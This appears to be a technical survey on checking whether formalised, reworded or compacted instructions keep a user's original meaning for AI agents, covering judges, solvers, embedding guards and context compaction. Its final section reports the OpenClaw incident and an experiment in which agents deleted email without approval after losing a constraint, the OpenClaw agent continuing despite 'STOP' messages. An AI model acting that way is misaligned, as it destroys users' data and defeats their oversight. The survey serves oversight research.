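Amster and colleagues argue that the instruction biases a model that reads it alongside the formula. After reading a request for sorting, for example, a model is inclined to see sorting in the formula whether or not it is there. Their tool, claimcheck, separates the reading from the comparison:

1. One model receives the formula and any definitions needed to read it, but not the requirement. It describes in plain English what the formula guarantees.
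2. Another model, the judge, receives this description and the requirement, but not the formula. It decides whether the two texts express the same guarantee and names any difference.

In one test, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array and return the rest, but the specification had one wrong index. The first model wrote that the result contains all elements except the last, and the judge flagged that this removes an element from the wrong end.

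The method could also catch the mistranslation of the mailbox owner's second rule as (delete ∧ client) → approved, which passes VERIMED's round trip. A model that hasn't read the owner's rule would describe this formula as "the agent deletes no client's message without approval". The owner wrote "move", so the judge could detect the difference.

#### What the test measured

The test set contains 3,234 pairs, each with a requirement and a formal text. The formal texts are specifications of short programs in the language Dafny and statements of competition mathematics problems in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. The two sides match in 1,854 pairs, many of which contain harmless rewrites, so a judge can't do well just by noticing edits. The other 1,380 pairs contain planted faults. All 182 faulty Dafny pairs still passed verification, although in 62 of them the fault was in the English requirement rather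 than the specification.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them. The score is the average of the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of faulty pairs rejected. Claimcheck scored between 87.9% and 93.1%, depending on the formal language, while asking Sonnet 4.6 a single direct question scored between 79.6% and 84.0%.

Some of that difference comes from the prompt. Claimcheck's judge had a list of harmless rewrites and common types of mismatch. With the same list, the direct question scored between 83.0% and 88.9%. The published recalls imply these error rates for Lean and Dafny:

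| Language | Method | Faults missed | Faithful pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Direct question with the list | 4.1% | 29.5% |
| Lean | claimcheck | 11.6% | 12.6% |
| Dafny | Direct question with the list | 7.7% | 14.4% |
| Dafny | claimcheck | 5.5% | 8.3% |

Most of claimcheck's improvement over the direct question comes from fewer false alarms. On Lean, it missed almost three times as many faults. That is a bad tradeoff for someone who wants to enforce a formula on an agent that can delete things, unless false alarms are so frequent that people stop reading them.

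When the first model could read the requirement, the judge caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the faults, presumably because the descriptions drifted towards the requirement. Showing the judge the formula as well as the description also lowered the score, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

How much claimcheck helps depends heavily on the judge. Amster and colleagues tried three other judges, using a version of claimcheck in which the judge also sees the formula. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 18.6 and 25.2 points higher with claimcheck than with direct answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, already scored between 91.4% and 94.8% on the direct question, and its claimcheck scores were within a point of its scores on the direct question with the list. Gemini's plain direct answers beat claimcheck with Sonnet 4.6 on three of the four languages, so choosing a better judge may help more than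 adding the extra step.

#### Real mistakes and planted ones

An earlier comparison had the opposite result. Amster and colleagues report that a project called Mathesis tested back-translation on Lean statements that a model had written and people had labelled. Back-translation had an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.85 for the direct question. Mathesis used an older model, DeepSeek-V3, for everything, which may explain part of the difference.

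But its faults were also real translation errors, whereas claimcheck's were planted. In the Isabelle and Rocq tests, 92% and 83% of the faulty statements were the negation of the right one, which is about the easiest fault to notice. So it is still unclear how much back-translation helps with the mistakes translators actually make. The test also used only short, self-contained texts, not anything like a long system prompt.

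A description can also leave out an important detail. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, had models explain 587 policies that control access to Amazon's cloud services, rebuild each policy from the explanation alone, and explain the rebuilt version. For models with reasoning, the average similarity between the two explanations was between 90.7% and 96.0%. Yet the share of rebuilt policies that were equivalent to the originals ranged from 36.0% to 93.7%, depending on the model.

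The detail may have been lost in the explanation or in the rebuilding. Either way, two policies that permit different things can have nearly the same description, and a judge that reads only the descriptions cannot tell them apart.

### Agreement between independent translations

Another approach is to translate the instruction many times and keep the most common meaning. This works if the right translation is more common than any particular mistake, so it can fail when a model repeats one mistake. VERIMED's test for ambiguity also relies on agreement among translations, as Hall and Eiers note, so it has the same weakness.

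Dai and colleagues give an example in which the vote fails. The task is to return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. They had Qwen3.6-Flash translate the task into logic 30 times and used a solver to group the formulas by meaning. Only five formulas were right. The largest group had eight formulas, all wrong because they allowed −1 even when a suitable position existed.

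For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the correct answer is position 1, counting from 0, but the winning formula also accepts −1. A program that stops searching too early and returns −1 would therefore pass. Taking more samples wouldn't help, because this model produces the wrong formula more often than the right one. Acar and Goldweber's entailment graphs avoid the problem by comparing formulas by logical strength instead of counting them.

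#### Forcing a different structure

Dai and colleagues try to make a model less likely to repeat its mistakes by having it write the formula in two artificial languages. They call these *contrapuntal languages*, after counterpoint in music, where independent melodies fit together. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes ten ordinary formulas for the task.
2. A program cuts each formula into fragments in two different ways and turns the fragments into building blocks. This produces two languages that can both express all ten formulas, but in which the same formula has a different structure.
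3. The model translates the instruction ten times in each language.
4. The system accepts a formula only if a solver proves it equivalent to one from the other language.

The mailbox owner's second rule is (move ∧ client) → approved. In one language, the model might assemble it from two blocks, "if the agent moves a client's message, then ___" and "the owner has approved". In the other, it might have to assemble five, with separate blocks for "if ___, then ___", "___ and ___", moving, clients and approval. A mistake that is easy to make with one set of blocks may be less likely with the other.

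They tested this on programming tasks from HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench. A formula counted as correct if it accepted all the reference examples and rejected every buggy program in the test. The table gives the share of accepted formulas that were correct:

| Tasks and model | Round trip | Vote | Contrapuntal languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-5.4 mini | 23.8% | 35.6% | 43.5% |
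| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash without reasoning | 53.6% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 70.6% | 62.7% | 68.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8% | 26.4% | 50.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash without reasoning | 32.6% | 43.7% | 55.6% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 41.1% | 57.9% | 63.9% |

Contrapuntal languages raised the share of correct formulas by an average of 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench, in relative terms, compared with the best alternative in each row. Even so, between 31% and 56% of the accepted formulas were wrong.

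The method also accepts far fewer formulas than voting. It accepted at least one for 29.8% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73.3% and 48.8% for voting. But the initial formulas included a correct one for only 39.2% and 13.0% of the tasks, so voting must often have accepted a formula when none was correct. Much of the value of contrapuntal languages comes from accepting no formula for more of these tasks.

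Changing the language reduced shared mistakes only modestly. On HumanEval+, when two formulas in the ordinary language were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning in 25.2% of cases, compared with 21.9% for pairs from the two artificial languages. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Both artificial languages come from the same ten formulas, and in most cases where the method accepted a wrong formula, none of those ten had been right.

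#### Disagreement that reveals an ambiguity

Disagreement between the languages can also be informative. One task asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word, but doesn't specify what to do if the word to look for is empty. Of 22 valid translations in ordinary logic, 13 required "true" for an example with an empty word and two required "false". A vote would have picked an answer without alerting anyone that the task left this case open.

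In one of the artificial languages, eight of ten translations required "false", and in the other all ten required "true". The model was more consistent within each language than before, but its readings differed between the two. Dai and colleagues note that such a contrast can show which reading the user might need to decide on, but not which one the user meant.

### Amazon's checks and the cases they do not confirm

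A system can also respond to disagreement by withholding a verdict. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes Automated Reasoning checks, an Amazon service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy.

Language models first translate the policy into logical rules, which an expert can review. When the chatbot answers a question, three models independently translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. A solver tests whether the translations agree. By default, if one differs, the service reports an ambiguous translation and gives no verdict. If all three agree, the solver checks the conclusion against the policy. The answer is *valid* if the rules and premises entail the conclusion, *invalid* if they entail its negation, and *satisfiable* if they entail neither.

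In one example, a pensioner with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot answers that it isn't. The answer is wrong because the park sells credits for less than their face value, and a visitor who uses them can get in for about $35.34. Without the credits, the normal price with the senior discount is $35.75. The service found the cheaper option and did not approve the answer, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both classified the answer as valid.

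#### What 99.4% soundness means

The service reached a soundness of 99.4% in a test with 563 question-and-answer pairs, each checked three times. Here soundness is the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not wrong approvals. A service that never approved anything would score 100%, so the number of approvals matters too:

| Method | Wrong approvals | Valid answers approved | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
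| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations | 10 of 179 | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) | 99.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 of 344 | 317 of 1,131 (28.0%) | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge, with extended reasoning | 49 of 671 | 622 of 1,131 (55.0%) | 97.1% |

About 5.6% of the service's approvals were wrong, and it failed to confirm 962 of the 1,131 valid answers. It gave no verdict on some of these 962 because the translations differed, while others did not follow from the policy according to its rules.

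Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 wrong approvals and 148 correct ones. The share of approvals that were wrong fell only from 7.8% to 5.6%, so the higher soundness came mostly from approving fewer answers. Sonnet 4.5's approvals were wrong 7.3% of the time, but it approved more than three times as many answers.

An and colleagues defend the trade-off for regulated businesses, where a wrong approval can do real harm and an unconfirmed answer can go back to the chatbot or to an employee. On policies from real businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the service classified as valid from 9% to 46%. The same approach would burden the mailbox's owner. If a check confirmed only 15% of the agent's acceptable actions, the owner would have to deal with the other 85%.

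### Review by the person

The test with 1,689 decisions used rules that nobody had reviewed. In a separate case study by An and colleagues, a person spent several hours revising the rules the service had derived from Ryanair's refund policy. The service then approved 20 of 44 valid answers, up from 11, and its wrong approvals fell from two to zero out of 18. The test was small, and the reviewer had used some of the test questions while revising the rules, so a new set of questions might show less improvement.

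The service pointed the reviewer to suspicious rules. For example, one rule refused a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, while another gave a refund to passengers who were denied boarding. The translator had not treated the second rule as an exception to the first. When a test question described a passenger who was denied boarding, the solver reported that the situation was impossible and listed both rules.

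#### Formal languages that read like English

Most people who instruct an agent can't read formal logic, so Councilman and colleagues designed a formal query language that resembles English and uses the same concepts as the user's request. The user confirms the query, and their system, Astrogator, checks the generated program against it. They tested how well the verifier sorts correct programs from incorrect ones, but not whether users notice a wrong query. Amazon's service similarly shows its rules in structured English. It fills in fixed templates such as "if … then …" so that a language model cannot introduce errors into the wording.

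People can miss errors in a specification even when its wording is readable. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check specifications for a robot team playing capture the flag. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. They saw each specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree.

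Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three answers. They preferred the English version, but it made no significant difference to their accuracy. They tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a losing plan. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but were just as confident when they were wrong.

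Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped once they found one winning plan, without considering whether another plan could lose. Someone who checked the sorting specification this way would see that it accepts a properly sorted list and never consider an empty list.

Such experiments are rare. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than its authors. In a later study, *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained graduate students rated machine-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones. The machine-written ones may have been good, but the study did not test whether the students could find errors.

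*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) warns that even formulas that pass its round-trip check should not be used in safety-critical systems without independent review by a formal-methods expert. That is sensible advice, but the capture-the-flag results suggest that an expert's confidence is poor evidence that the formula is right.

#### Showing what a formula allows

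People may do better when a program works out the consequences of a formula for them. Vatsa and colleagues built PolicySummarizer, which calculates exactly which files or other resources an access policy makes available. A language model then simplifies the result, and the tool discards the simplified version if it differs too much from the original.

Forty-one people with software backgrounds reviewed policies, first from the raw text and then with the tool. The number who correctly listed everything that an overly permissive policy allowed rose from 25 to all 41. In another task, participants had to say which access a rewritten policy had removed. The two versions were equivalent, so the right answer was "none". Sixteen people (39%) got this right from the raw text, and 38 (93%) did with the tool.

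Everyone used the tool second, on policies they had already seen, so practice probably accounts for some of the improvement. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that it could explain about half of the gain on each of these tasks. A similar summary for the mailbox owner might be "the agent may archive any client's message without asking". This makes the mistake in (delete ∧ client) → approved much more obvious than an English paraphrase of the formula does.

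#### Tests as examples

A reviewer can also judge single cases, as developers did in a study of TiCoder. They judged code correctly about twice as often with the tool as without it. That study is the most direct evidence that examples help people catch errors, but it was small and concerned programs rather than formulas.

Amazon's service creates examples directly from the rules. A solver finds a situation that the rules cover and works out the outcome they imply, and the user decides whether that outcome is right. If the outcome is wrong, the fault must be in the rules, because no language model translated the example into logic.

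Lahiri describes an automated test for specifications that needs only some correct pairs of inputs and outputs. A program changes each output to a wrong one and checks whether the specification rejects it. The test found a flaw in a specification for finding the shared elements of two lists. Experts had rated this specification as strong, but an empty list satisfies it because it requires everything in the result to be in both lists without requiring everything in both lists to be in the result. Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixed it. The test also found several other specifications that human reviewers had mislabelled.

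These tests depend on which cases someone includes and which wrong outputs the program tries. Examples that a solver generates from the rules are also limited to the rules' vocabulary. If the rules have no term for leaking a password, the examples will never show the owner an agent doing it.

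## Telling a reworded goal from a changed one

An agent often rewords its owner's instructions and works from the new version, for example when it restates the goal in a plan, translates it, or passes it to a sub-agent. A check on the new version has to accept any rewording that keeps the meaning, however different the words, and reject any that changes it even slightly. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since a check that accepts everything meets the first and a check that accepts only exact copies meets the second.

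Suppose the mailbox owner wrote "delete nothing until I confirm". "Delete only after my approval" is a faithful paraphrase, but "delete nothing unless I object" changes the meaning. Read literally, it lets the agent delete if the owner says no, but not if the owner says yes. This changed version keeps three of the original's five words and the paraphrase keeps only one, so a check that measures shared wording will wrongly rank the changed version as closer to the original.

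### Similarity of embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A program accepts the new text if the cosine is above a fixed threshold.

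Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a guard that a working agent system used to detect instructions whose meaning had changed. The guard raised an alarm when the cosine similarity between the original and edited instructions fell below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 edits that changed the meaning, and it caught none of them, because the lowest similarity was 0.832. One edit replaced "withhold" with "administer" in an instruction about giving a study drug to participants with chest tightness, and the two versions had a similarity of 0.9608.

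A higher threshold would not have fixed this, because 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, in the same range as the harmful edits. The results also varied by type of change. The table gives the probability that a changed version scores as further from the original than a faithful rewrite does, so guessing would give 0.5:

| Change | First test set | Separately written test set |
|---|---|---|
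| "Must" became "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| A quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| A constraint disappeared | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Most of these figures are worse than guessing because reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully can replace nearly every word. In Frias's test sets, typical reversals shared about 72% of their vocabulary with the original, and full restatements about 6%. The cosine depends heavily on wording and topic, so changing one decisive word barely affects it, and a high score cannot guarantee that two instructions mean the same thing. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found the same problem with factual answers. When they changed only the key fact in a correct answer, the average cosine between the two versions was 0.91.

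A lower score doesn't prove that the meaning changed either. In Hall and Eiers's round trip on the pain-relief pump, the new texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with the originals, although the formulas ended up equivalent. That is lower than the score for "withhold" and "administer", though the two studies used different embedding models.

The best two of Frias's nine embedding model configurations separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well when the amount of shared wording was held constant, with probabilities of 0.79 to 0.90 on the same scale. But the guard still did no better than guessing when it used one of them, because the amount of shared wording varies in real edits. The test sets were small and Frias audited only one deployed system in full, so other guards may do better.

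### Entailment in both directions

A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Two texts mean the same thing if each entails the other.

Entailment needs to be tested in both directions. The owner's instruction to delete no messages until they confirm entails "Delete no client's messages until I confirm", but this narrower rule lets the agent delete newsletters at once. Testing only whether the original entails the new version would accept the narrower rule. Testing whether the new version entails the original should reject it, because a rule about clients' messages doesn't entail a rule about all messages. If only this second test succeeds, the new version is stricter than the original, which may be annoying but is safer.

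NLI models often fail to recognize paraphrases of different lengths. Hoche and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of correct answers, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris.", and found an average similarity score of only 0.29 out of 1. NLI models also miss real changes. When Frias replaced the embedding guard with an NLI model, it scored 0.831 on the first test set but 0.533 on the separately written one, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

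### Clustering by meaning

Semantic entropy uses two-way entailment to measure how much a model's answers vary in meaning. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe three steps: sample several answers to the same question, group those that entail each other, and calculate the entropy of the groups,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose an agent states its goal ten times. If eight statements require the owner's confirmation and two wait for an objection, the entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.50. If all ten agree, it is 0.

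The entropy is also 0 if all ten statements describe waiting for an objection. Low entropy shows that the agent is consistent, but not that it has kept the owner's goal. To test that, a program has to add the original instruction to the pool and check whether it is grouped with the agent's statements.

As with repeated translations, a small sample can miss a rare version of the goal. McCabe and colleagues found that this makes the standard calculation underestimate the entropy at typical sample sizes.

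Grouping errors matter too. *Anchor and Check* (2026) used a small NLI model to group short answers, and an audit of 200 merged pairs found that 8% clearly did not belong together. Hoche and colleagues improved the detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 settings by replacing only the component that compares two answers. These tests used factual questions, but instructions with conditions and exceptions are probably harder to group.

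### Comparing formulas with a solver

A solver can compare the two versions once both are written as formulas. The owner's instruction is ¬delete W confirm, and the changed version is ¬delete W object. The solver would immediately find a case that only the changed version allows, in which the owner objects and the agent then deletes a message.

Solvers are good at detecting the small edits that embeddings miss. In Hall and Eiers's test with planted faults, the comparison detected all 64 changes that stopped an alarm from triggering, 63 of 64 that removed a condition for switching modes, 62 of 64 that altered a value, and 60 of 64 that altered a limit.

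The errors come mainly from translating the goals into formulas. Unless both formulas use the same variable for *confirm* and *approve*, the solver will treat the two words as unrelated and reject the faithful paraphrase. If the translator uses a single variable *owner_replied* for both confirming and objecting, the solver will accept the changed version. Simple true-or-false formulas also don't naturally distinguish "must" from "should", so a translator may give both the same formula.

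### Asking a judge

The most direct method is to show a language model both versions and ask whether they mean the same thing. The model can recognize that "approval" and "confirm" are equivalent here without anyone defining a vocabulary, but it sometimes flags differences that aren't real and misses ones that are. When Amster and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether English requirements matched specifications in Dafny, it wrongly reported a mismatch in 20% of the pairs that matched. It also missed a quarter of the mismatches where the error was in the English requirement rather than the specification.

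People also find it hard to judge small differences in force. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked 129 people and GPT-5.4 mini which of two texts expressed more certainty. The model's answers correlated with the consensus at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average person. But the people agreed so little with one another (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) that the consensus is a weak standard for judging answers. People may disagree just as much about whether changing "must" to "should" has weakened a goal.

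### Why tests need harmless rewrites

Test sets for these methods usually start with matching pairs and damage some of them. A judge can then score well by detecting edits, without comparing what the texts mean. Amster and colleagues guarded against this by adding 1,029 rewrites that preserve the meaning to a set of 825 unedited matching pairs and the faulty ones. A judge that rejected every edited pair and accepted the rest would score 100% without the rewrites. With them, it would accept only 825 of the 1,854 matching pairs, and the average of its scores on matching and faulty pairs would fall to 72%.

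Real judges seem somewhat more likely to reject a pair that has been edited. Even with a list of harmless rewrites in its prompt, Sonnet 4.6 accepted 70% to 92% of the untouched pairs, depending on the formal language, but only 64% to 82% of the rewritten ones.

A good test set also has to separate meaning from wording. Frias does this with four versions of each instruction, which for the owner's deletion rule might be:

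| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Delete nothing until I have confirmed | Delete only after my approval |
| Changed meaning | Delete nothing unless I object | Clear out whatever you like without asking |

Embeddings would appear to work extremely well in a test that used only the top-left and bottom-right versions, because comparing the wording would be enough to get the right answer. None of the four software test suites that Frias examined contained a case like the bottom-left one.

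Changes in the scope of a negation need their own test cases. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) describes CondaQA, a set of reading questions about passages that contain a negation. Each passage has a paraphrase, a version that moves the negation and a version that removes it. For example, moving the negation in "He didn't go to the store, but he went to the park" might give "He went to the store, but he didn't go to the park." A model passes only if it answers correctly for the original and all three versions.

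Someone also has to show that the supposedly harmless rewrites keep the original meaning. A proof can show this for formal texts. For English, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had three people compare each rewritten policy with the original on six points, including its force, scope and exceptions, and accepted a rewrite only if all three found no difference on any point.

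### When the judge's own instructions change

A judge that checks an agent also works from written instructions, often the owner's rules. Its verdicts should not depend on the wording of those rules.

A judge model's verdicts can change even when the wording stays the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the identical test. The outcome changed for 21.2% of the prompts, although the overall score moved by only about one point. A study of wording therefore has to subtract the variation between identical runs.

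Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, did this for 25 judges and 880 items. On average, rewording the question reduced agreement by a further 18.1 percentage points when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. The reduction was 5.7 points for judging whether a statement was true, 4.5 for choosing the better response and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Much of the coherence reduction comes from the five-point scale, since it fell to 7.4 points when the researchers grouped the ratings into high and low. A yes-or-no question is therefore safer than a score for checking a goal.

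Weng and colleagues tested judges that decide whether an agent's behaviour complies with a safety policy, which is closer to the mailbox owner's situation. They reworded the policy without changing its meaning, and separately replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. The two middle columns show changes in addition to those that repetition alone would cause:

| Judge | Changed on repetition | Extra changes, all equivalent rewrites | Extra changes, exceptions moved to the front | Changed under a lenient policy |
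|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions was the most disruptive equivalent rewrite for three of the five judges (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2). Making the policy lenient changed at least three times as many verdicts as any equivalent rewrite, so Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength seems too harsh. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model, showed no extra verdict changes from rewording, though it still contradicted itself when judgments were repeated.

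Other results vary widely. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) found that agreement was 0.89 when judges repeated the same prompt but about 0.40 across five wordings, where 1 is perfect agreement. Human annotators given the same five wordings reached 0.80. By contrast, *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that one judge gave the same verdict on 92% of 300 conversations after its prompt was changed.

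Subasic and colleagues also found that the embedding similarity of two prompts did not predict whether judges would agree under them. Combining verdicts from several wordings made the results more stable but required extra calls to the model.

### Same meaning, different behaviour

Rewording an instruction can also change what the agent does, even when its meaning stays the same. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) translated the Claude Code system prompt into Mandarin, French and Spanish and tested how well four models followed 22 of its instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5's average score fell from 0.85 with the English prompt to 0.74 with the Spanish one. Mistral Medium 3.1 did better in Mandarin (0.82) than in English (0.73).

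Scores on single rules changed far more than the averages. Haiku scored 1.00 in English and 0.00 in Mandarin on the rule against using the to-do list while saving code changes. When Mason replaced the command with a list of settings, such as "Disabled: TodoWrite", Haiku's Mandarin score rose to 1.00. Mason argues that commands have different force in different languages, while statements of fact carry over more easily.

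Some translations lost information, so phrasing alone didn't cause every drop. The Spanish version translated the name of the Explore tool as the ordinary verb "explorar", and Haiku's score on that rule fell from 1.00 to 0.22. The tests were also small, with one test per rule and three trials each. Still, they show why an owner who rewords an important rule should test the agent again, even if the two texts appear equivalent in every comparison.

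### How small changes add up

An instruction may pass through many rewordings, each of which seems acceptable:

1. Delete nothing until I confirm.
2. Check with me before you delete anything.
3. Let me know before you delete anything.
4. Keep me informed about deletions.

Version 2 leaves out that the owner has to say yes. Version 3 doesn't require an answer, and version 4 lets the agent report a deletion afterwards, which the first version forbids. A lenient judge might still accept each change from one version to the next.

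Checking each version's similarity only against the one before can miss a large total change, because small angles can add up. If each version has a cosine of c with the one before, the cosine between the first version and the one n steps later can fall as low as cos(n · arccos c), as long as the total angle is no more than 180°. Four steps of 0.96 can end at 0.42, and two steps of 0.60 can end at −0.28. Judges' errors can also accumulate. If each rewording has a 2% chance of introducing a change that the judge misses, and the errors are independent, 20 rewordings have a 33% chance of introducing at least one. Proven equivalence avoids this problem because if version 1 is equivalent to version 2 and version 2 to version 3, then version 1 is equivalent to version 3.

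Repeated rewriting causes errors to accumulate. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng et al., 2025), small models translated texts into another language and back up to 100 times. One news item was about a lorry driver fined after his load wrote off a passing car. After ten rounds through Thai, the story was that a bus had been fined, and after 100 rounds, that a small car had received compensation. Translating through French distorted the texts much less, and stricter prompts and less randomness in sampling also helped.

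Errors accumulate faster when they tend to go in the same direction. Belem and colleagues found that most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a text more certain as less certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of sentences from radiology reports more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Rewording could similarly change an agent's note that a contract "may have expired" to "has expired", and the agent might then delete the contract.

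Shifts don't always accumulate over repeated rewrites. In the scientific texts that Belem and colleagues tested, most of the shift came with the first rewrite. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that, for most models, similarity to the original dropped at first and then stayed about the same as paraphrasing continued. But a text can lose an "until" condition and still score as highly similar to the original.

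The simplest protection is to compare each new version with the original instead of with the previous one. This takes no more comparisons, and a judge that accepts every step from version 1 to version 4 is much more likely to notice the difference when it sees "delete nothing until I confirm" next to "keep me informed about deletions".

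## Whether the goal survives when the agent summarizes its own history

On a long job, an agent ends up working from its own summary of its instructions. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The owner's messages, the model's replies and the results of every tool call count towards that limit. *Compaction* frees space by replacing this history with a short summary. If the summary leaves out "delete nothing until I confirm", the agent carries on without the rule, and the owner may find out only after the agent has deleted something.

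### How compaction works

Coding agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI all use much the same procedure, which Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe:

1. The agent's software counts the tokens (words and pieces of words) in the history.
2. When the count passes a threshold, the software sends the history to a language model with a request for a summary.
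3. The summary replaces the history, and the agent continues from there.
4. New messages and results accumulate after the summary until the count passes the threshold again.
5. The model then summarizes a text that already contains the previous summary.

A rule missing from one summary is therefore likely to be missing from later ones, unless the user repeats it. Agents often keep the full transcript on disk, but summarizing it again for every request would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes each time.

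Rules are safer in the system prompt than in the conversation. OpenCode, the agent used in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), puts the system prompt back unchanged next to each summary, so any rule the developer wrote there is kept word for word. A rule that the owner typed into the conversation is lost unless the summary includes it.

### Why limits disappear before the objective

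Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, not on the constraints it needs to continue correctly. Some compaction prompts encourage this. For example, one in Anthropic's documentation lists "the state, next steps, learnings" as things to include but doesn't mention constraints.

The objective also leaves traces in the work that a constraint does not. From a half-sorted inbox or a list of next steps, an agent can tell that its job is to tidy the inbox, but not that it has been leaving messages alone because the owner told it to.

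Summaries also have limited space. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Context Compaction* that histories of about 100,000 tokens shrank by a factor of 182 on average. Longer histories did not get much longer summaries. One model wrote 672 tokens about a history of 10,000 tokens and 857 about a history of 100,000, so a single sentence from the owner competed with far more text for space in the second summary.

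### The inbox incident and an experiment based on it

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her account, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the agent's history is summarized, and she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process.

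The agent began deleting messages in bulk. In the screenshots that Willison describes, Yue writes "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" while the agent keeps running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent later admitted violating her instructions.

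The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to Yue herself. A lost instruction would explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after she told it to stop.

Wang and colleagues built an experiment around the incident. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 messages and nearly the same instruction. The delete tool had no approval step, so only the instruction could keep the model from deleting messages. The history was compacted once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then sent a message such as "Keep going", which did not authorize any deletions.

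In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction. After compaction, it deleted messages without approval in 30 sessions. When the scripted user restated the constraint right after compaction, the number fell to 13.

The researchers produced the 100 sessions by continuing each of 20 runs with five different messages. Only five of the 20 summaries kept the constraint, although the compaction prompt had a heading for constraints. The agent deleted messages in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary had lost the constraint (37%) and in 2 of the 25 whose summary had kept it (8%). This contrast is better evidence than the rise from 0 to 30, because an agent may be more inclined to delete things late in a job whether or not compaction has happened. However, the contrast rests on only 20 summaries.

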